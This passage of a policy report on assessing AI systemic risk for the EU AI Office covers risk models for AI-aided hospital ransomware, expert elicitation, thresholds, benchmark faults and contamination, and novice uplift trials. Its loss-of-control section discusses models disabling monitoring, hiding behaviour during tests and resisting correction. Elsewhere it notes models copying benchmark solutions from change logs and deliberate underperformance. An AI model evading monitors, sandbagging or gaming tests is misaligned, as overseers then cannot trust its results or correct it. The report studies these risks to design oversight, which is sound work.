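For Model M's baseline, this gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × €4 million, or €40 million a year. Of the 200 attempts, 100 find a flaw, 20 of those get in, and 10 of those encrypt the files, at €4 million each. "Expected" means the average over many years, so there might be six successes in one year and fifteen in another.

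Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps, so it applies only to attempts that have got that far. Suppose someone asks an expert how likely an average group is to spread through a hospital network. The expert thinks of all 40 groups, most of them clumsy, and answers 0.2. But the groups that have already broken in are better than average, and half of them succeed in spreading. With 0.2 in place of 0.5, the formula gives 4 successes and €16 million, less than half the right figure.

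The probability of success is P(s1) × P(s2 | s1) × P(s3 | s1, s2), where the bar means "given that". SaferAI's experts condition each step only on the one before it. This is simpler and gives the same result as long as everyone understands that success at one step implies success at all earlier ones. The wording of the questions should make this explicit.

Some attacks can succeed by more than one route. If a group could get in through the flaw with probability 0.2 or with a stolen password with probability 0.1, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.30, which counts twice the cases where both routes work. Model M's baseline leaves out the password route, so it is probably too low. SaferAI's models have the same weakness because they are built on the simplifying assumption that no routes exist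 beyond those included.

The formula also treats the number of attempts and the chance of success as unrelated, but more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. If Model M doubled the chance of success and this doubled the number of attempts, the harm would quadruple. Murray and colleagues do not yet include this link in their models and list it as future work. Until there is a better method, the workshop can at least ask for an estimate of attempts that assumes the higher chance of success.

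### Asking experts for the numbers

Where statistics are missing, assessors have to ask experts. Open discussion is a bad way to do this because people tend to follow the most senior or most confident person. The Delphi method, described in 1963, uses repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion to avoid this problem. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), later versions added ways to weight experts by their performance and to express uncertainty, and such methods are now standard in high-stakes fields.

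SaferAI used a version called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers, then revise them alone, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. For example, an expert might estimate that of 100 groups with a usable flaw, between 10 and 40 would get into a hospital, with a best guess of 20 and 80% confidence in the range.

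A best guess is usually the most likely value, which can differ from the average that the formula needs. Suppose the experts think an attack on a hospital most likely costs €3 million but could cost anywhere from €2 million to €10 million. SaferAI's method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives €4 million. Using the best guess alone would give a baseline of €30 million instead of €40 million.

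To estimate the effect of AI, the organisers show the experts about five test tasks of rising difficulty. For each task, they ask the experts how probable a step would be if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The answers link test scores to probabilities, so assessors can update the risk model with a new AI model's results without reconvening the experts.

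A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates. It draws one value for each quantity from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly harms. SaferAI takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

The method takes a lot of experts' time. In the cyber study, one ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons, in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The quality of their answers varied. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks at a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number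 of attackers, than about probabilities. The organisers should therefore spend most of the discussion on the number of attempts and the harm per success, where disagreement can change the result most.

To test whether a reviewer would catch bad numbers, the team also gave one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which had falsified values and reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person. An assessor could repeat the exercise in every workshop with little effort.

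### What the published models found

The human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the rest, a language model played five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these differences, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

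The estimated risk with the best AI models of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by hobbyists. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in the two sets of hacking tests the team used. In some scenarios AI mainly raised the number of attacks, while in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they caused.

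The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The team suggests two causes: the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The second cause has nothing to do with AI's effect on crime, so these results are not evidence that AI makes such attacks less likely. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

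Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment to trace how nuclear power stations and similar systems could fail, and how likely each path to failure is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace causal chains forwards and backwards from each one, and document their uncertainty and reasoning in a workbook. According to Murray and colleagues, the method splits the probability of a harmful scenario into three factors: the probability that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. This is quicker than estimating every step, but it gives less help in choosing tests, because "harm follows" covers everything from the first break-in to the last encrypted file. Murray and colleagues also warn that the search can produce an overwhelming number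 of scenarios. The AI Office could use the method to check whether the workshop has overlooked a danger, and reserve the step-by-step model for the scenarios that matter most.

### Setting the threshold

The workshop should set the threshold before anyone sees a test result, because afterwards people who want a particular decision will argue for a threshold that produces it. For Model M, the threshold is €50 million (illustrative) of added expected harm a year on top of the €40 million baseline, or €90 million in total. If the best estimate of the residual risk reaches the threshold, the AI Office asks the provider to reduce the risk. If only the upper end of the estimated range reaches it, the assessors test further.

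Working backwards from the threshold shows where Model M's abilities would matter most:

| Change from the baseline (illustrative) | Successes a year | Added expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every group finds a flaw (0.5 becomes 1) | 20 | €40 million |
| The chance of getting in rises from 0.2 to 0.45 | 22.5 | €50 million |
| Attempts rise from 200 to 450 | 22.5 | €50 million |
| Attempts rise from 200 to 300, and the chance of getting in from 0.2 to 0.3 | 22.5 | €50 million |

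Even a model that always found a flaw would stay below the threshold if it changed nothing else. A model that raised both the number of attempts and the chance of getting in by half would reach it. The assessors should therefore choose tests that measure how much Model M helps with getting in and how much time it saves.

The €50 million limit can't be calculated from the risk model alone, because how much harm a society accepts is a political question. Regulators in other industries have set such limits. Murray and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Officials could start with a limit for all cyber offence and divide it among the scenarios. If they accepted €250 million of added harm a year and the hospital scenario accounted for a fifth of the risk, its share would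 be €50 million. The estimate of one-fifth is the weakest part of this method, because nobody has modelled the rest of the risk.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. If the baseline includes AI models that are already available, each new one may seem to add little. Five models that each add €20 million a year to the one before would all stay below the threshold, but together would add €100 million a year. The assessors should therefore keep AI out of the baseline and record the comparison with other models separately. Keeping AI out of the baseline will become harder over time, because SaferAI could use statistics from the years before most attackers had AI, but newer crime figures already include AI's effects.

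Some providers consider clauses that would let them change their own safety approach if a competitor releases a more dangerous model. The Code's Signatory Taskforce discussed these "marginal-risk clauses" on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office insisted providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to make signatories apply the Code consistently. If every provider could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a more reckless competitor, standards could fall across the whole industry.

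The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may draw on joint forecasts with other providers. A shared forecast would help the AI Office prepare harder tests in time, but it could also hide that one provider expects to reach a higher tier much sooner than the rest, so the AI Office should also ask for each provider's own estimate.

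### What expected harm hides

In a second scenario, attackers slip harmful code into an update of the patient-record system and shut down hospitals across the Union for weeks. If this would cost €40 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, its expected harm is €40 million a year, the same as the baseline of ten ordinary attacks.

A threshold for expected harm treats the two scenarios alike, but they need different responses. Insurers and health ministries can plan for ten attacks at €4 million each and learn from every one. In the second scenario, nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000 on average, so experience gives almost no warning, and when the attack comes, no hospital budget can cover the damage.

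Severity bands solve part of this problem. The assessors sort events by how much harm a single one would do, and set a separate limit for each band. In the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues, bands of severity run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and assessors combine them with bands of likelihood. Each band spans orders of magnitude, so an expert only has to decide whether an event is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, without claiming to know that it is 1 in 730. For Model M, the bands could look like this (illustrative):

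| Harm from one event | Limit on what the AI model may add |
|---|---|
| Below €10 million | €50 million of expected harm a year |
| €10 million to €1 billion | A 1-in-50 chance a year |
| Above €1 billion | A 1-in-10,000 chance a year |

If Model M raised the chance of the €40 billion attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would add €40 million of expected harm and stay below the general threshold. But the added chance of 1 in 1,000 would be ten times the limit for the top band.

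The rare events also need their own risk models, as Murray and colleagues recommend. They say that their ranges capture uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes, and probably underestimate total harm where a few extreme events cause most of it. Even with separate models, the limits for the highest band remain hard to check, because no test can establish a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

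### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The €50 million limit is a risk threshold. A capability threshold is based on what the AI model can do in a test, for example "breaks into 10 of 20 simulated networks with a command line". Most providers' frameworks rely on capability thresholds, as does the Code. For each of the Code's four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It may add risk estimates to these tiers but can't replace the tiers with them. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do.

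Assessors can check within days whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and the provider has little room to dispute the result. But the same score triggers the same response whether 40 groups or 4,000 want to carry out the attack. Assessors also can't tell from the score whether a safeguard is sufficient because, as SaferAI points out, nobody has measured how much the safeguard lowers the risk.

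A risk threshold takes all of this into account, but it requires many more assumptions, which makes it easier to manipulate. A provider could get below €50 million without improving its model's safeguards by persuading the assessors that there are only 100 attempts a year.

Risk thresholds and capability thresholds work best together. Experts at the workshop can use the risk threshold to work out which test results would be worrying, and then set those results as capability thresholds. If they agree that an AI model that breaks into 10 of the 20 simulated networks would raise the real chance of getting in to about 0.45, then 10 of 20 becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers a full risk estimate. The regulator then has a rule that is quick to apply and a reason for it that others can examine.

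### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Model M's estimated harm of €40 million a year is the product of five guesses, although it looks like a measurement. Suppose the experts' plausible ranges are 100 to 400 attempts a year; probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.3 to 0.7 for the three steps; and €2 million to €10 million of harm per success. The yearly harm would be €1.8 million with every value at its lowest and €784 million with every value at its highest. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But even if the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the harm could easily be anywhere from roughly €9 million to €150 million, so it could be well below or well above a threshold of €50 million.

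The usual defence of numerical estimates is that words such as "moderate" rest on the same guesses and hide them. The Code accepts risk estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Two experts can agree that an attack is "unlikely" without noticing that one means 1 in 5 and the other 1 in 100. If they wrote down numbers, they would find the disagreement and could look for its cause. Numbers are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If the damage statistics then don't change, the modellers know they have to review the model.

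This reply is convincing about comparison and learning, though it comes from an organisation that develops such models. It doesn't show that the numbers are good enough to decide a case. An official who reads "€40 million" is likely to remember that figure and forget the range. Checking the estimates against real outcomes is also difficult because AI models, attackers and defences all change at the same time, as Murray and colleagues concede. A regulator that acts on a euro threshold today would go beyond the method's recommended use.

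The assessors should therefore use the numbers, but their decisions shouldn't depend on small differences between estimates. Estimates of €300 million and €3 million of added harm can reasonably lead to different decisions. If a decision depends on the difference between €45 million and €55 million, the assessors need better evidence about whichever input contributes most to the uncertainty. If a provider submits a rating in words, the AI Office should ask what range of numbers it represents.

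### Loss of control and manipulation

Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits the Code's other three risks, but have tested it in depth only for cyber offence. They note that loss of control has no baseline in the ordinary sense, because the risk does not exist without AI.

Counting how often a model works on long tasks without supervision, and multiplying this by the chance that it evades its controls, doesn't work either. All copies of a model share the same training, so if one copy tends to disable monitoring in a certain situation, a million others will probably do the same. Treating them as independent attempts would be badly wrong. A model might also hide the behaviour during tests. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of having underestimated a model's abilities to outweigh every other figure in the calculation.

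It still helps to break the path to harm into steps. For loss of control, the steps could be that the model tends to resist correction, has access to the tools it needs, gets past the monitoring, and causes harm that people can't easily reverse. The assessors can test some of these steps and check whether the provider has blocked others, for instance by denying the model access to its own weights. They can then set a threshold for each step instead of a yearly sum in euros. For example, they might require that the model never gets past the monitoring in 500 varied trials in which it has a reason to try. Even if it never did, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6% per trial, at 95% confidence. That is far too high if the model runs millions of tasks a day, so the provider would need a second barrier that doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

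For harmful manipulation, it is better to start with the number of people reached and the average effect on each than to count attempts. A campaign may send ten million messages, hardly any of which has a clear result on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign reaches two million voters and changes the votes of 0.5% of them. Those 10,000 votes could decide an election with a margin of 8,000, but not one with a margin of 300,000. The harm depends on circumstances unrelated to the AI model, and few people would accept a price in euros for a distorted election.

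For influence campaigns, the baseline should be what the same group could achieve with human writers and ordinary advertising. The threshold could be a stated increase over that baseline in the number of people whose views or votes a campaign changes for the same budget. Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments but can't easily tell how long the effect lasts or how much of it survives opposing campaigns, so assessors should give a range for both.

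## Choosing public and private tests

After the workshop on Model M, the assessors have a list of steps, a probability for each and a threshold. They need tests that show how far the model changes those probabilities. They should choose these tests by starting from the steps in the risk model. Popular tests have scores that are available and easy to compare, but they may be unrelated to any of those steps.

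### Matching tests to steps

For each step, the assessors write down what the model would have to do that the attackers can't do themselves. For the step of getting in, this could be "adapt attack code to an unfamiliar network, using a command line and without human corrections". They then look for a public test of that ability. If no public test comes close, they ask a contractor to build a private one. They record whatever the tests still miss as a gap.

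The tasks also need a range of difficulty. If a test has only easy tasks, assessors can't use the workshop experts' estimates for models that can solve hard ones.

Public tests for cyber offence are fairly easy to find. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, describes the field as quite mature. The field has tests of offensive skills, targeted phishing and autonomous attacks. The study's example is CyberSecEval, a public set of tests from Meta that follows industry standards. The other tests in this table are illustrative.

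| Part of the path | Public test | Private test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | None | Timed exercise in which novices work with and without Model M | No test shows how many more groups would try |
| Finding a usable flaw | Programs with flaws that are already public | Patient-record software with flaws that the contractor planted | The real product is much larger |
| Getting in | CyberSecEval's tests of autonomous attacks | 20 simulated company networks | No human defenders; hospitals may have older equipment |
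| Spreading and encrypting | Hacking puzzles that involve several machines | One simulated hospital network | Results from one network may not carry over to others |
| Harm per success | None | None | Hospitals have to say which files they could least do without |

The two figures that matter most for Model M are the chance of getting in and the number of attempts. The assessors can test the first quite well, but the second depends partly on what criminals decide to do, which the assessors can't learn from a model. They should also note whether each gap between the test and real conditions is likely to make the model look more or less dangerous than it is. An undefended network is easier to break into than a real one, so it makes the model look more dangerous. If the company networks have newer equipment than most hospitals, the model may look less dangerous.

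The available tests fit the other risks less well. One of Vanschoren's examples for manipulation is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money. But the risk model for manipulation counts people who change their views or votes, and an AI that can persuade another AI may not be able to persuade people. For loss of control, the study lists METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model can complete alone half the time. This measures a model's ability to work without help, but doesn't show whether the model resists correction.

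### What the best-known tests cover

Providers already publish scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the Code these benchmarks cover. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five widely used benchmarks, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

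A language model then sorted every question by which of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) it tests. To check the sorting, researchers labelled 597 questions by hand. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make up facts, and 31.2% tested unreliable performance (one question can count for both). No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The team also worked out which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four risks, because the Code doesn't specify this.

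| Risk | Share of all questions | What most of these questions test | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Made-up facts and social bias | 642 on persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 1.7% | Harmful use of abilities, lawlessness | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Conflict with human values | 0 on evading oversight |

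The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because most of it comes from a general-knowledge exam, where a wrong answer counted as a made-up fact. The questions on human values mostly ask about ethical theories and come from philosophy exams.

The study's choice of benchmarks makes benchmark coverage look worse than it is. The six include no coding tests and none of SecureBio's biology tests, although OpenAI and Anthropic both report results from those. A general-knowledge exam also can't be expected to contain many questions about hacking. The study still supports a narrower conclusion that is useful in practice, which is that a provider can't back a claim about cyber offence with general benchmarks, however many it has run.

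Vanschoren addresses an earlier decision about which models should count as posing systemic risk. The proposed triggers combine capability tests, which measure what a model can do, with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it produces harmful output. Every model would first take cheap general tests and some quick ones for manipulation and loss of control. Only models above a capability threshold, or intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to expensive tests of specific risks. The proposal is the author's opinion, not the Commission's, and draws on the third draft of the Code.

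For Model M, the same idea means adding a safety benchmark to the 20 networks, to measure how often the model complies with harmful requests when its safeguards are on. MLCommons's AILuminate does this for 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time. The failure rate should be read alongside the model's capability. A weak model that writes useless attack code for anyone who asks will fail the benchmark without endangering anyone, while a strong model that refuses 99% of requests could be much more dangerous, because an attacker can ask a hundred times. Prandi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect general ability rather than safety.

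### How public tests wear out

Anyone can inspect a public test, repeat it and use it to compare providers. A provider that disputes its score can point to the item it considers wrong, and a judge can look at that item too. Public tests should therefore be the default wherever they suit a step of the assessment.

However, public tests become less useful over time because their questions get into training data (contamination) and the best models reach the top of the scale (saturation). Many also contain errors that nobody notices until someone has a reason to look. Two tests of programming ability had all of these problems. They require skills similar to those used in hacking, such as navigating and changing unfamiliar code.

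OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It contains 500 problems from open-source software, each reviewed by three experts before publication. The model receives a description of a fault and has to correct the code, which is then checked automatically. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. For example, some checks accepted a correction only if it used a function name that the description didn't mention.

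That is about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of the sound problems and no others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. An official who saw progress slow might have thought the models were reaching their limits, when the test left almost no room for higher scores.

The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three providers about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of some problems, sometimes including the original correction. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned release notes that gave away the missing detail. Faulty checks therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and the total score doesn't show how far the two effects cancel out.

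OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but that test had similar problems, and OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher classified 200 of these as broken, or 27.4% of the whole test. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks.

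The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it passed at least 56. Some of these had checks so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. Other passes may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' change logs.

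OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones the industry trusts. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check its findings.

In a safety assessment, faults that lower a model's score are worse than faults that raise it. Suppose a configuration error makes 4 of the 20 simulated networks impossible to break into. A model then has to break into 10 of the remaining 16, or 63%, to reach the capability threshold of 10 networks, although the workshop meant to set the threshold at 50%. A model that should trigger a full risk estimate could therefore stay below the threshold.

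### What private tests solve and what they cost

Private tests keep the questions out of training data. The AI Office also has reason to keep its questions secret because, unlike an ordinary programming question, a good question about pathogens or hospital networks can itself help an attacker.

Private tests are never completely secret. Testers who run one on a provider's service send the tasks to the provider's computers, which is why the Commission can order the provider to switch off logging. The contractor's staff also know the tasks, and some may later work for a provider.

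Errors are the more serious problem. SWE-bench Verified had at least 82 faulty problems even though three experts had reviewed each one. There is no reason to expect a contractor's private test to start with fewer errors, and far fewer people can check it. Researchers elsewhere can't repeat the test, and the British and American institutes can't compare their results with it unless the AI Office shares it.

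Private tests also make it harder for providers to defend themselves. A provider answering the Commission's preliminary findings might be told only that its model broke into 12 of 20 undisclosed networks. It then couldn't object that three of them had passwords stored in an open folder. The AI Office should therefore reserve private tests for cases where the tasks are dangerous to publish or an important decision depends on the score. It usually doesn't need them for a screening pass.

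To reduce these drawbacks, the AI Office could publish two or three of the simulated networks as examples, along with the scoring rule and the logs of one successful and one failed attempt. Providers could then object to the method before it affects them. The examples should be chosen at random, because a contractor might otherwise pick its best work.

Independent experts could also review the whole test under a duty of confidentiality. They would attempt the tasks themselves and check whether the scoring rejects attacks that work. The same experts could later review a provider's objections. The provider would receive a log of what its model did, without details that identify the network, and state what it disputes. A reviewer would then inspect that network and decide whether the objection is valid. The provider would not see all the evidence, and a court may not consider this process sufficient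 to support a large fine.

Pairing a private test with a matching public one helps to detect contamination. The contractor builds 40 networks to the same specification and publishes 20 chosen at random. A model that has seen none of them should do about equally well on both halves. If, a year later, a model breaks into, say, 16 of the public networks but only 9 of the private ones, it has probably trained on the public half. AILuminate mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. SWE-bench Pro also combines public and hidden tasks, with 731 public, 858 held-out and 276 private, according to the software vendor Verdent. OpenAI reported faults only for the public tasks, so the number of faults in the hidden ones is unknown, a common problem with private tests.

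Finally, the contractor can rotate the tasks. If it replaces 5 of the 20 networks every six months, the 15 that remain each time make it possible to compare old scores with new ones, and the whole set is new after two years. The AI Office can publish the retired networks, provided they aren't dangerous, so that outsiders can look for faults that affected earlier assessments. The redacted version of an assessment report has to address how much may be revealed about tasks still in use.

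### When a benchmark is not enough

Low scores on a benchmark used to be good evidence of safety. If a model did worse than experts on written questions about virology, it was unlikely to raise a beginner to expert level. METR (2026) points out that this reasoning no longer works, because models now do better than experts on most of these tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. A score this high can't rule out the risk, but it doesn't prove that a beginner with o3 could do the laboratory work.

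Assessors need an expert red team when the outcome depends on an opponent who adapts. A fixed set of harmful requests shows whether Model M refuses those requests, but not what happens when an experienced intruder splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces or spends a week looking for a way around the filter. Vanschoren likewise warns that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms. A red team is also the best choice for unprecedented attacks, for which no one has written test questions. But its findings depend heavily on its members, so the record should give their skills and the hours they spent.

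An uplift study is necessary when a step depends on what people manage to do with the model. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other available means. For Model M, the assessors could give teams of novices a usable flaw and have them try to get into a simulated hospital network, half with the model and half with ordinary tools. This would directly measure the quantity in the risk model, whereas the test on the 20 networks measures only what the model does alone. But the study would be expensive, because it would need about 54 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.2 to 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level. The AI Office could afford this only in a full investigation, and probably not in all of those.

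### The novice biology trial

Few researchers have run such a study in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a marker peptide. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

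The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, with 77 people, could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group they came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, success in all three core tasks.

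Four people in the language-model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

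Many specialists had expected a clearer effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without the models and 27% with them.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the language-model group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.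 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

On computer-based tasks, models of the same generation made a much larger difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of written and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. Because the tests were public, some participants found the questions of two benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of them early.

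The two studies give strong reason not to treat a written test as a measure of practical help, but they are much weaker evidence about current models. Participants in the laboratory trial used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in its last weeks. METR counted four new frontier models during the trial, and providers have released several generations since. No laboratory trial with models from 2026 seems to be public. A provider therefore can't cite the result as evidence that its newest model gives novices little help, and assessors can't assume that 2.62 is still an upper limit. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their figures as a worst case.

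The internet group's success rate will stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on any AI model. It gives assessors a measured baseline of 6.6% for these tasks, where previously they had only opinions. However, the figure is based on five people, and the tasks left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

METR, one of whose staff helped to run the trial, proposes repeating such trials about twice a year with several models at once and relying on benchmarks in between. This schedule makes sense only if the provider can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't work for models with open weights. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, but money matters too for the AI Office,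 because one such trial would cost roughly as much as each lot of the tender would receive over all three years if the budget were split equally. Sharing the cost with other countries' institutes or the providers would be more realistic, as long as the providers don't control the design.

### Admitting and retiring tests

The AI Office should check every test against the same criteria before anyone runs it on a model. The limits below are a proposal, and the entries for Model M are illustrative.

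| Criterion | Requirement | The 20 simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The test matches a named step in the risk model | Getting in |
| Headroom | The threshold lies well inside the scale, and the best model is not near the top | Threshold 10; best model so far 12 |
| Known error rate | Independent experts have checked the tasks and found at most 5% faulty | 1 of 20 faulty, since repaired |
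| Human reference score | Novices and experts have taken the test under the same conditions | Novices 1; professional testers 14 |
| Cost | Money and staff time suit the depth of the assessment | €300,000 to build; three person-weeks per model |

An official can easily misread a model's score without a human score to compare it with. A score of 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test is twice what specialists scored, but an official who didn't know that could take it for a failure. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives later scores on the same test of 28% for novices with language models and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. An assessor who compared only the models' scores would miss how little of that ability the novices could use.

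The annual cost of a test also depends on how long it stays useful. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. If the simulated networks also last 18 months, their upfront cost of €300,000 comes to €200,000 a year, excluding the cost of running them.

Vanschoren suggests that a multidisciplinary group of experts should review benchmarks and update them every six months. The AI Office could adopt that interval and retire a test from standard assessments as soon as one of these conditions applies:

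- The best models solve more than 90% of the sound tasks.
- Reviewers find that more than 10% of the tasks are faulty and the contractor can't repair them quickly.
- A model can reproduce private tasks, or does much better on the public half of a test than on the private half.
- The step that the test measures no longer appears in any current risk model.

The AI Office should itself decide when to retire a test, because the contractor that built the test wants to keep it in use and a provider with a bad score wants it dropped. Before a test is retired, the assessors should run it and its replacement on the same two or three models, so that officials can still compare results over time. A retired test can sometimes stay in the screening pass. Contamination raises scores, so a low score on a leaked test is still evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless faulty tasks or deliberate underperformance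 explain it.

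## Running the tests so that results can be compared

For Model M, the assessors now have 20 simulated company networks, one simulated hospital network and a few public tests. Even with these tasks fixed, testers still choose the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the rule for what counts as success. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

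### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The games have little to do with systemic risk, but they show how much a test set-up can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. Under the "Standard" harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses two functions that OpenAI designed for its models. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the other condenses long conversations. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider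 Adapter, far above its best result under the Standard harness.

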